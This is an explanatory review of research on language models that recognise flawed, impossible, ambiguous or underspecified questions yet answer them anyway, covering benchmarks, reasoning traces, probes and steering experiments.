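# Language models that recognise a flawed request and answer it anyway

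## What the failure is and how it is studied

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. Chatbots built on such models answer questions on almost any subject, and they often answer questions that have no answer. For example, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, because cotangent is cosine divided by sine and the sine of −540° is 0. Du and Hu (2026) report in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* that models nevertheless return 0.

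In many cases, the model makes this error even though it can tell that the question is flawed. When asked to check the same question, a model often identifies it as flawed, and in models whose internals researchers can inspect, the internal activity differs between flawed and sound questions. The know-act gap is the difference between how often a model recognises flawed requests and how often its ordinary answers mention the flaw. For example, a model that flagged 90 of 100 flawed questions when asked to check them, but mentioned the flaw in 15 of its ordinary answers, would have a gap of 75 percentage points.

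Most work on internal activity uses open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models in these studies have between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters. Outsiders cannot examine the internal activity of the strongest commercial systems, so a result from a small open model may or may not hold for those systems.

### Kinds of flawed request

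A flawed request is one that nobody should answer as posed, because it is impossible, rests on a false premise, lacks needed information or is ambiguous.

A structurally impossible question has no valid answer under a formal rule. Examples are dividing 84 by 0 and adding 5 to the word "hello" in Python, which produces an error. Anyone can verify the flaw by applying the rule or running the code. Researchers can also pair each impossible question with an answerable one that differs in a single feature, such as 84 divided by 7. The question must state its domain, because −9 has no square root among the real numbers but has two among the complex numbers. The right response is to say that no value exists and explain why.

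Whether a premise is false depends on facts about the world. "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" assumes that some leopards have wings. The grading instructions in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) accept either a plain refusal or a reply that points out the mistake and then answers a corrected question. Correction matters more when the prompt also contains a sound question. In *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) give a prompt which states that quenching is the same as tempering (they are different heat treatments of metal) and then asks how enthalpy applies to metallurgy. GPT-4 explained enthalpy without correcting the false statement, but a good reply would have done both.

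A question with missing information can have many possible answers and no way to choose between them. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests from Meta, uses the query "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" The dose depends on the dog's weight, so the model should ask how much she weighs. The researchers also made flawed requests in bulk by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. In a related kind of test, the researcher supplies a passage and asks about something it leaves out. The answer may exist elsewhere, but the model should say that the passage does not give it.

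An ambiguous request has more than one reading. "How many people live in Georgia?" could refer to the country or the US state, depending on what the user meant. The model can ask which one the user meant, or it can answer for both and label each answer.

Flawed requests don't divide into clear categories. Kirichenko and colleagues sort their material into six scenarios, which they describe as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and some of these (questions to which nobody knows the answer, matters of opinion, events after a model's training) involve no flaw in the request. An old school mathematics puzzle, which lists the animals on a ship and asks for the captain's age, could count as missing information or as nonsense. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) found that models mostly declined the obvious puzzles of this type but answered some subtler ones.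 The failure is not confined to small models, since o3, a leading OpenAI model of that year, "solved" 29% of all the nonsensical problems.

*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) proposes that in all these cases the model answers a different question from the one the user asked. When it gives a definite dose for the dog, it is answering for a dog of some invented weight. The idea fits the opening example fairly well, since 0 is the correct *tangent* of −540°, though nothing in the output shows that the model switched to the tangent.

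Good responses to a flawed request include abstention, which is declining to answer the question as posed, and objection, which is saying what is wrong with it. "I don't know" in reply to the cotangent question is abstention without objection. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) sets a strict standard for objections. It treats an input as a set of premises plus a query, and calls the input flawed if the premises contain any inconsistency, inaccuracy or contradiction. A response passes if some part of it identifies a specific flaw and explains it clearly, even if the response also answers the query in full. Expressing vague unease is not enough. Kirichenko and colleagues are more lenient and count caveats and expressions of uncertainty as abstention, so rates from different studies are not directly comparable. A model can also raise its score on flawed requests by objecting to everything.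 Measuring over-refusal, which is declining or disputing a sound request, requires including sound requests in the test.

### Ignorance and refusal of harmful requests

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated wrong answers caused by missing knowledge from errors that models make despite having the knowledge. They asked Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each trivia question six times, and counted the knowledge as present if the correct answer appeared every time and absent if it never appeared. They then repeated the known questions in altered settings, which ranged from a simple instruction to be factual to a run of earlier wrong answers. The models got 4% to 24% of the known questions wrong in these settings. Adding a demand for factual and precise answers corrected 9% to 51% of those errors, depending on model and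 setting, but at most about 3% of errors on questions where the knowledge was absent.

All of those trivia questions were sound. For a flawed request, the relevant knowledge is knowledge of the flaw. A model that never learned the difference between quenching and tempering lets the false statement pass because it lacks that knowledge, so it has no know-act gap on that item. Showing a gap therefore requires evidence, on the same questions, that the model recognises the flaw and that it still answers as if the request were sound.

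Refusing a harmful request is a separate problem. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), describes the decision to abstain with three scores between 0 and 1: *a* for whether the request is answerable, *c* for the model's confidence in its reply, and *h* for agreement with human values. The system should abstain fully if any score is 0, answer fully if all are 1, and abstain partially in between. A request for bomb-making instructions may be answerable, and the model may be confident in its reply, but it should refuse because *h* is low. The cotangent question is harmless but fails on *a*. Training a model to refuse the bomb request therefore does not necessarily teach it how to handle undefined cotangents.

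### From question to answer

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes a hidden state for every token, a list of numbers that is commonly a few thousand long. Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread* that the state at one position can draw on the states at earlier positions but never on later ones, and that the next token comes from the state at the last position after the final layer. If the states over "cotangent of −540°" contain some sign of a problem, that sign can affect the reply only if it reaches the end of the prompt. The model then appends the chosen token and repeats the process.

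Language models are trained in stages. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Instruction tuning trains it further on examples of requests and good responses. Preference training then makes the model more likely to give responses that are rated higher by people or by a reward model, which is a second model trained to imitate people's ratings. If raters like agreement, this stage can encourage sycophancy, which is agreeing with or pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy. Some models have a further stage that rewards answers a program can verify, mostly in mathematics and code.

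### Probes, directions and AUROC

To find out whether hidden states distinguish flawed requests from sound ones, researchers collect the states for many labelled examples of both and train a probe on them. A probe is a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum of the numbers in one hidden state. The researchers then test whether the probe correctly classifies examples that were not in its training data.

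A direction is a line in the space of hidden states along which a property varies. One simple way to find a direction is to average the states for flawed requests and the states for sound ones, then subtract one average from the other. A new state's score is how far it lies along that direction. Steering intervenes by adding a multiple of the same direction to the hidden states while the model writes.

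Studies usually summarise such scores with AUROC (also written AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen flawed item scores above a randomly chosen sound one. Suppose a probe gives two flawed questions scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three sound questions scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The flawed question scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a flawed and a sound question, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and a value well below 0.5 means that sound items tend to score higher than flawed ones.

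AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 10 to all five scores would leave it at 0.83, but a rule to object whenever the score exceeds 0.5 would then object to every question. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a real example in a related task. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. The model answered yes every time, although only half of the conclusions did follow. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

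A detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable. If one request in 100 is flawed, and a threshold catches 80% of the flawed requests but also flags 10% of the sound ones, only about one in thirteen flagged requests is flawed.

### Three meanings of recognition

"The model registers the flaw" may mean that it points out the flaw when asked. Ahn and colleagues told GPT-4 that a classifier tested on balanced data had 95% accuracy, 90% precision and 85% recall, and asked for its F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall. GPT-4 computed 0.874. When asked whether the question had a problem, it correctly replied that the three figures cannot all be true. With 100 positive and 100 negative items, 85% recall means 15 misses and 90% precision means about 9 false alarms. Those 24 errors in 200 items put accuracy near 88%, not 95%.

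A reply like this is good evidence that the model can identify the flaw when asked to check for one. It is weaker evidence about what happens when the model answers normally, because the check itself hints at a problem and sets off a different computation. The test also needs sound questions, because a model that said yes to every check would otherwise seem able to detect flaws.

The phrase may instead mean that a probe can read the flaw from hidden states. This needs no hint, and the measurement can come from the same run that produces the bad answer. It is harder to say what the probe has found. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes for truth that failed on negated statements, apparently because they had learned another feature that correlated with truth in the training examples. A probe for impossible questions could likewise have learned to detect short prompts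 or unusual numbers. Even if the probe tracks the right property, the model may not use that property. Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) noted that it is not obvious what good probe performance means, and Barez, Wu and colleagues repeat the caution for current work in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). In Laubrock's example, which covers six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions, probes separated human-written from AI-written German texts well, but the models' own answers did not and often ranked the texts in reverse.

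If every probe fails, *Representation in large language models* treats this as strong evidence that the information is absent, though evidence that could be overturned. *Before the Choice* (2026) limits the conclusion to the probes and examples tested. This narrower conclusion seems safer for any study that tried one type of probe at a few layers.

In the last, causal sense, changing the signal changes the answer. To connect readable information with behaviour, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends removing or altering the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected. If steering along a "flawed" direction makes a model call sound questions undefined, and steering equally far in a random direction does not, the "flawed" direction can influence the reply. Of the three kinds of evidence, this is the strongest that a signal matters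 to behaviour. It doesn't establish that the model relies on the signal without steering, because steering can move hidden states to values that ordinary prompts never produce.

None of these findings implies awareness. Du and Hu use "the model knows" as shorthand for a signal that a simple linear classifier can detect before the reply begins, and a spam filter "knows" spam from ordinary mail in much the same sense.

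## What models say when asked to check, and what they write while reasoning

The simplest way to measure the know-act gap is to ask a model the same question under different prompts and compare the replies. Ahn and colleagues used three prompts. The plain one was "Please answer the following question". The second added a hint that if the model could not answer because of issues in the question, it should state what prevented a valid answer. The third, the checking prompt, asked the model to say yes or no to whether the question had an issue that prevented a valid answer, and to explain.

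### The FaultyScience benchmark

For this comparison, the team built FaultyScience, a collection of more than 15,000 flawed questions, mostly from science and engineering. About 100 undergraduate and graduate students contributed questions with errors that could arise naturally in coursework, such as contradictory conditions or a missing quantity. The team removed unscientific questions and those with obvious faults, and two trained annotators independently judged each remaining question. Both agreed that 2,610 questions were unsolvable or ill-posed as written. Only one annotator thought so for another 13,198, which suggests that many of these flaws are debatable. The 1,000 test questions come from the group both annotators agreed on, with 125 from each of eight disciplines.

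The table gives the percentage of test questions on which each model recognised the flaw.

| Model | Plain prompt | With hint | Asked to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8 | 40.1 | 95.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.0 | 24.5 | 90.8 |
| GPT-4 | 34.9 | 48.6 | 88.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2 | 27.8 | 75.2 |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are no guide to today's leading systems. For the models tested, though, there was a very large gap between how many flawed questions they flagged when asked to check and how many they handled properly under the plain prompt. Qwen2.5-72B flagged 950 of the 1,000 questions and handled 108 properly. Even if all 108 were among the 950, that leaves 842 questions that it flagged when asked to check but treated as sound under the plain prompt. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives at least 532.

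The hint raised every score, by between 10.5 points (Llama) and 29.3 points (Qwen), but no model reached 50%. This may be partly because models were asked to object only if they could not answer, and a model that corrects a flawed question without saying so can answer it. With the plain prompt, GPT-4's score also varied by subject, from 7.2% in computer science to 58.4% in engineering.

Ahn and colleagues then compared 646 pairs of GPT-4 replies. In each pair, GPT-4 answered a question under the plain prompt but flagged the same question when asked to check it. In about 35% of the pairs, it did the arithmetic without considering whether the situation was possible. In one question, a deck starts with 543 club cards, Jake has 561 of them in his hand, and the task is to find how many are in the deck after he returns 111. GPT-4 answered 93, which is 543 − 561 + 111. When asked to check the question,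 it replied that Jake holds more clubs than exist.

In about 25% of the pairs, GPT-4 answered the sound part of the prompt and ignored the rest, as when it explained enthalpy but did not address the false statement about quenching. In about 12%, it gave a useful-sounding reply to a question it had called incoherent or invalid. For example, a garbled question about rock formations in which geologists search for oil begins "What are the uses of the folded layers" and ends "are called synclines?" GPT-4 replied that synclines often form oil reservoirs. Ahn and colleagues attribute these replies to a preference for helpfulness. That is possible, but the reply would look the same if the model had produced the most familiar kind of text about folded rock and oil. More than a quarter of the pairs fit none of these three patterns.

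### A test with no sound questions

Every FaultyScience test question is flawed, so a model that replied "yes, there is an issue" to everything would score 100% under the checking prompt. Qwen2.5-72B's 95.0% therefore doesn't show how well it distinguishes flawed questions from sound ones. It would be an excellent detector if it flagged only 5% of sound questions, but if it flagged 90% of them, almost all of its score would come from a tendency to answer yes regardless of the question.

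GPT-4's explanations help to decide between these readings. On the F1 question, it gave the correct reason, which a habit of saying yes would not produce. Its explanation on the syncline question is less convincing. Oil usually collects in anticlines, which fold upwards, while synclines fold downwards. GPT-4 was right to answer "yes" when asked to check, but it cited the grammar and a mixture of two concepts, and never mentioned anticlines. It therefore didn't identify the geological mistake that its ordinary answer made.

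The scoring of ordinary answers also widens the gap. GPT-5, the judge, counted a reply as a success only if it recognised the fault and did not then give a substantive answer based on corrected premises. A reply that says quenching differs from tempering and then explains enthalpy would fail, though it is probably the most useful reply to that prompt. The checking prompt has no such condition. Some of the gap between the table's first and last columns therefore comes from the scoring rule, but it is impossible to tell how much without a count of corrected answers.

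*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) uses a finer scale for problems with a missing premise. A model can silently invent the missing fact, openly state an assumption, abstain, give a conditional answer or ask for the fact, and the scale ranks the last two above a generic refusal. The test set has 274 human-verified problems. For the owner who left out the dog's weight, "50 mg if she weighs 10 kg, and 5 mg more for each extra kilogram" is a conditional answer. It invents nothing and is more useful than "I don't know". A scale like this would show how many of the FaultyScience failures were silent and how many were reasonable repairs.

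### Ambiguous questions, with clear ones for comparison

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) compared how models respond to ambiguous questions with whether they recognise the ambiguity when asked. It used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset built from search queries. Human annotators had marked 575 of these questions as ambiguous and 425 as clear. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous, for example, because different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Qwen family answered the questions in one test and judged whether each was ambiguous in a separate test. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, then labelled each reply from the first test for whether it contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

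Most models answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions, and the lowest rate was 85.7%, for Qwen2.5-7B. The models very rarely asked clarifying questions, as the last column of the table shows. The two columns before it show how often each model called a question ambiguous when asked to judge. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: clear questions | Asked for clarification: ambiguous questions |
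|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2 | 60.5 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3 | 49.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2 | 41.4 | 0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 63.3 | 0.3 |

GPT-4o called 80.3% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but it also called 61.9% of the clear ones ambiguous, so only about 18 points depend on whether the question was in fact ambiguous. The difference was 24.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did best, and 1.5 points for Qwen2.5-14B, which is close to no recognition. The better models still have a gap between judgement and behaviour, but it is far smaller than a test on ambiguous questions alone would suggest. For GPT-4o, such a test would show a know-act gap of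 about 80 points.

Some of the false alarms were probably real ambiguities that the annotators missed. However, Su and Cardie also tested 2,460 questions, each rewritten to spell out a single reading, and GPT-4.1 called 52% of those ambiguous too.

These results give some reason to discount Qwen2.5-72B's 95.0% on FaultyScience, since two smaller models from the same family flagged well over half of the clear questions here. The size of the discount is unknown, because how often a model flags questions depends on the prompt and the kind of flaw. GPT-4, for example, flagged 88.1% of the FaultyScience questions but only 15.0% of the ambiguous ones in this test.

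Su and Cardie repeated both tests with Wikipedia passages supplied alongside each question. The passages made the answers more accurate and clarifying questions even rarer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked for clarification on 0.3% of ambiguous questions, down from 2.3%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 2.4%, down from 4.9%. In the judgement test, GPT-4o flagged 62.4% of the ambiguous questions, down from 80.3%. Su and Cardie conclude that the passages mainly act as a cue that the question is answerable. But GPT-4o's false alarms on clear questions fell even further, from 61.9% to 35.8%, and the gap between the two rates grew for nine of the ten models. With the passages, most models could therefore tell ambiguous questions from clear ones somewhat better, even though they were less likely to ask the user for clarification.

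Two features of the labelling limit these results. Under Su and Cardie's categories, a reply that gives the answer for each reading ("in the 1982 film it was…, in the 1999 film…") counts as a plain answer, even though it handles the ambiguity well. The judge's labels are also inconsistent. GPT-4.1 answered 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, asked for clarification on 0.3% and never refused, so at least 99.2% of its replies should count as answers with nothing added, but the judge put only 91.7% in that category. With that much noise, the difference between clarification rates of 2% and 5% means little, but the gap between 5% and the 50% or more that most models flagged is too large for noise to explain.

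### Doubt in the written reasoning

Asking a model to check a request always hints at a problem. Reasoning models offer evidence without that hint, because their training leads them to write out their reasoning, often thousands of tokens of it, before the final answer. If a model writes in its reasoning that a number is missing and then supplies one in its answer anyway, the same reply contains both the recognition and the failure.

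Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, studied this with mathematics problems that lack something essential. In a sound problem, the premises support exactly one answer to the question. When one premise is removed, the remaining ones support either no answer or more than one. Their largest set has 582 grade-school problems, each with one number removed. Another has 50 formulas with undefined symbols, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?"

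One of the grade-school problems asks for the original price of a book that Kyle bought for $19.50, but no longer states the discount. GPT-4o replied that it needed the discount and offered to finish the calculation. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, noted early in its reasoning that the discount was missing. It then considered a standard 25% discount, sales tax and the possibility of a trick question, and finally gave a price based on its own assumption.

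This was typical of DeepSeek-R1. On the 582 problems, it wrote an average of 3,246 tokens, compared with 1,226 on the intact versions, and abstained 16.5% of the time. Fan and colleagues call this pattern missing-premise overthinking. GPT-4o wrote about 200 tokens on both versions and abstained from 46.9% of the flawed ones. One of the formula problems asked for the value of ((γ)) + Ξ without defining either symbol. The reasoning model s1.1-32B wrote more than 60 paragraphs about possible meanings, settled on Greek numerals (γ is 3 and Ξ is 60) and answered 63.

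Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o read the models' reasoning paragraph by paragraph and mark any paragraph suggesting that a condition might be missing. On the grade-school problems, it marked at least one in 83.3% of the replies from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, 95.5% of those from DeepSeek-R1, 99.6% of those from QwQ-32B and 100% of those from s1.1. The first doubt appeared early, between the second and fourth paragraph on average. Yet the DeepSeek-trained Qwen model abstained in only 24.6% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 16.5% and s1.1 in 16.0%.

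Fan and colleagues report these rates of doubt only for flawed problems, so, as with FaultyScience, there is no rate for intact problems to compare them with. Reasoning models often write "wait" and "maybe" on problems they can solve, and a model that began its reasoning on every problem with a doubt would also score 100%. There is some evidence that s1.1 expresses more doubt when a problem is flawed. The words "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" appeared about 85 times in its average reply to a flawed problem and about 8 times in its average reply to an intact one. The replies to flawed problems were longer, but the words were still roughly four times as common per token. AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, allows a more direct check because it contains both answerable and unanswerable questions, and its results suggest that some of the written doubt is indiscriminate. When the judge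 read the reasoning as well as the final answer, it counted more of the unanswerable questions as recognised, but it also counted more of the answerable ones as abstentions, especially for s1.1.

A stricter definition of recognition gives much lower figures. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) counted a problem as detected only if the model explicitly recognised in its working that a condition was missing or ambiguous. They used mathematics problems with missing premises and questions on history, science and medicine from AbstentionBench. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B detected the flaw in 45.3% of cases and abstained in 18.6%. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking detected it in 52.9% and abstained in 21.1%. A human audit of 200 abstentions found an explicit detection in every one. The difference between the two rates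 is therefore a fair estimate of how often a model recognised the flaw and answered anyway, which was 26.7% of the questions for the first model and 31.8% for the second.

These gaps are large, but they account for a minority of the failures. Out of every 1,000 flawed questions, the DeepSeek model answered 814, and in 547 of those cases its written reasoning never stated that anything was missing. The Qwen model did not explicitly identify the flaw in 471 of its 789 unsupported answers. The models may have had an internal sign of the flaw in these cases, but their written reasoning contains no evidence of it.

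Gu and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the models to check first that they had all the necessary information, say so if they did not, and otherwise answer briefly. Abstention rose to 52.7% for the DeepSeek model and 65.8% for the Qwen model, and both abstained in more than 90% of the cases where they detected a flaw. Detection rose less, to 56.5% and 72.8%. Unlike the FaultyScience comparison, this one included sound questions as a control. Both models still answered at least 98.8% of these, so the instruction did not make them object to everything. However, correct answers fell from 91.8% to 89.1% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to 94.0% for Qwen.

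### Interrupting the reasoning

Some models do not state a conclusion about the flaw while reasoning, but will give one if a researcher interrupts them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested this on five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used competition mathematics problems with a fault introduced, such as an expression that uses the symbol ⊗ for an undefined operation. The prompt told the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. Even so, abstention rates ranged from 16.9% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B to 54.2% for Qwen3-14B.

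In some failures, the model invented a missing detail, such as a $9.99 handling charge, and used it to give an answer. In the others, it was still going over the problem when it reached the 10,000-token limit, sometimes after writing that information seemed to be missing.

Liu and colleagues interrupted these failed runs at intermediate points and asked for an immediate answer. The model could then abstain correctly in more than half of the endless runs. The share was lower among the runs that ended in an invented answer, and it rose with model size. When asked at the same points why the problem was unanswerable, the models often gave the right reason.

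That last request tells the model that the problem is unanswerable, so a correct explanation shows only that the model can find the fault with help, not that it had already found it. The request for an immediate answer is better evidence, although a run with many stopping points gives the model many chances to produce an "I don't know". Liu and colleagues also found that models abstained less often at the stopping points in failed runs than in runs that ended in a correct abstention. The tendency to abstain therefore seems to have been present but weaker in the failed runs, which fits the data better than the idea that the model had decided the problem was unanswerable and hid its conclusion.

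### What reasoning training did to abstention

More reasoning might produce more objections, since it gives the model more room to notice a problem. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with AbstentionBench, which combines 20 datasets and has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, together with answerable ones. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A small Llama model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

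The team compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. Average recall fell from 66% for Llama 3.3 70B to 46% for its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and from 71% for Qwen2.5-32B to 43% for s1.1-32B, a mean drop of 24 percentage points. Accuracy on answerable questions rose slightly, from 78% to 81% in the Llama pair and from 75% to 80% in the Qwen pair. Recall also fell on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning training helps most.

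Longer reasoning did not improve recall either. Kirichenko and colleagues made s1.1 answer after between 512 and 4,096 tokens of reasoning. With more tokens its accuracy improved, but its recall stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. Size made almost no difference among the ordinary Llama 3.1 models, which had a recall of 66% at 8 billion parameters, 64% at 70 billion and 68% at 405 billion.

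*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* extends the comparison to six model families with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. The prompt encouraged abstention by warning that information might be missing and telling the model to stop as soon as it noticed. The reasoning models still did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. Their instruction-tuned counterparts did better on the unanswerable ones, mainly because of four of the six pairs. The reasoning models mentioned the missing information within about the first quarter of their working, but often spent the rest trying to fill it in. If a problem left out the number of students on a campus, for example, the model might estimate a typical figure and calculate with that.

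In the same study, 83 people judged a small set of such questions. They recognised unanswerable questions more reliably than the reasoning models did, and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. The comparison slightly favours the people, because they first had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", which amounts to a checking prompt.

Comparisons between released models cannot isolate the cause, since the two versions may differ in more than their reasoning training. Kirichenko and colleagues came closer by testing Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. In the 70-billion-parameter version, recall rose from 49% in the base model to 57% after instruction tuning and 67% after preference training, then fell to 66% after the last stage, which rewards verifiable answers. In the 8-billion version, the last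 stage lowered recall from 53% to 51%. Recall fell in the reasoning models too, but by 24 points rather than one or two.

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's replies to the unsolvable formulas. On the grade-school problems, the retrained model wrote much longer replies and abstained less often than before. So a model can pick up the habit by imitating another model's reasoning, without itself being rewarded for correct answers. But most of those 50 replies failed to abstain, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of imitating reasoning on sound problems.

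OpenAI's o1 is an exception to this pattern. Its average recall on AbstentionBench was 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%. On Fan and colleagues' grade-school problems, it abstained 55.7% of the time, more than any of the ordinary models they tested. OpenAI has not published enough about o1's training to show why.

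## Reading recognition from the model's hidden states

In many failures, including most of the unsupported answers that Gu and colleagues counted, the model never writes in its reasoning that anything is missing. Researchers can still study these cases with probes, because probes read the hidden states before the model writes anything.

### How to build a probe

In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026) used one of the simplest methods to build probes for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B. They gave the models passages followed by questions, only half of which could be answered from the passage. The researchers then recorded the hidden states at every layer for the few fixed tokens that chat software adds after the user's message to mark where the reply should start. They chose these tokens because the model has by then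 processed the whole question but has not begun its answer. For each layer and token, they took the difference between the average states for unanswerable and answerable questions as a direction.

A hidden state in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 numbers, but the arithmetic works the same way with two. Suppose three sound questions produce the states (0, 3), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and three flawed ones produce (3, 6), (4, 7) and (5, 5). The averages are (1, 2) and (4, 6), so the direction is (3, 4), which has length 5. The point halfway between the averages is (2.5, 4). A new state (x, y) then gets the score

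[3(x − 2.5) + 4(y − 4)] / 5

The score measures how far along the probe's direction a question's hidden state lies from the midpoint between the flawed and sound averages. The average flawed question scores 2.5 and the average sound one −2.5. A new question with the state (4, 4) scores 0.9, and one with the state (3, 3) scores −0.5. With a threshold of 0, the probe classifies the first new question as flawed and the second as sound.

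The halfway point is not always the best threshold, so Lavi and colleagues used a separate batch of labelled questions to find the one that came closest to catching every unanswerable question without flagging any answerable one. They also compared directions from different layers and tokens, and chose the one that most raised the probability of the reply "unanswerable" when added to the hidden states. The best layers were near the middle of each model.

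Many other studies use logistic regression, which adjusts the weight on each number in the hidden state until the scores fit the labels. It can pick up differences that the two averages miss, but it can also fit peculiarities of the training questions.

### The 2023 study of unanswerable questions

The claim that models recognise unanswerable questions even when they answer them comes largely from *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). The paper tested three instruction-tuned models, Flan-T5-xxl (11 billion parameters), Flan-UL2 (20 billion) and OPT-IML (30 billion), on questions about a supplied passage.

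The questions came from three datasets. SQuAD 2.0 contains unanswerable questions that look plausible for their passage. One asks what style followed Early Gothic, but the passage covers only what came before it. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches. To make these unanswerable, the researchers paired each search with the most similar paragraph that did not contain the answer, taken from the same article. MuSiQue questions require facts from several paragraphs, and in the unanswerable versions at least one of those facts is missing.

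Each model answered the questions with a plain prompt and with one that included a hint, such as "If it cannot be answered based on the passage, reply 'unanswerable'". The researchers also trained logistic-regression probes on the hidden state at the first token of the reply, using 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions per dataset. The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for how well the models' replies and the probes identified the unanswerable questions. The probe scores are for the plain prompt.

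| Dataset | Model | Replies, plain prompt | Replies, with hint | Probe, first layer | Probe, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Flan-T5-xxl | 37.3 | 91.5 | 40.1 | 89.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Flan-UL2 | 46.3 | 92.3 | 39.4 | 90.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | OPT-IML | 43.9 | 85.4 | 48.4 | 82.8 |
| Natural Questions | Flan-T5-xxl | 5.7 | 85.6 | 23.0 | 86.1 |
| Natural Questions | Flan-UL2 | 13.8 | 83.9 | 42.2 | 87.3 |
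| Natural Questions | OPT-IML | 21.8 | 85.3 | 40.8 | 85.5 |
| MuSiQue | Flan-T5-xxl | 8.2 | 74.7 | 47.4 | 77.5 |
| MuSiQue | Flan-UL2 | 6.8 | 67.3 | 15.1 | 78.3 |
| MuSiQue | OPT-IML | 17.1 | 54.1 | 45.6 | 75.5 |

On Natural Questions, the hint raised Flan-UL2's score from 13.8 to 83.9. That is only slightly above the score of about 82 that a rule calling every question unanswerable would get, because 69% of the test questions in this dataset were unanswerable. But Flan-UL2 did not call every question unanswerable. With the hint, it gave exactly the expected answer to 54.3% of the answerable questions, compared with 53.1% without it. Across all models and datasets, the hint lowered this measure by an average of about 7%.

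The last-layer probes did well even without the hint, scoring between 75.5 and 90.4. Adding the hint greatly changed the replies but changed most of the probe scores by less than one point. The hint therefore affected how far the model acted on the information much more than how easily a probe could read it. The one large exception was OPT-IML on MuSiQue, where the probe's score rose from 75.5 to 84.9.

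The first-layer probes were a weak baseline because that layer represents each token before the model has combined it with the rest of the text, so it contains nothing about the passage. Calling every question unanswerable was a stronger baseline, scoring about 67 on SQuAD and 57 on MuSiQue. The last-layer probes beat it by 16 to 24 points on those two datasets, but by less than 6 on Natural Questions, where it left little room for improvement.

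Slobodkin and colleagues also looked at replies the models generated but did not return. Beam search, a common way of generating text, keeps several candidate replies and returns the most probable. With three candidates, Flan-UL2's top reply gave an F1 of 50.1 on SQuAD. The score rose to 65.4 when the researchers counted a question as recognised if any candidate was a reply like "unanswerable" or "I don't know". The same rule lowered exact-match accuracy on sound questions by at most 7.7 points. The drop would have been far larger if such replies appeared among the candidates for every question, regardless of whether the model recognised a flaw.

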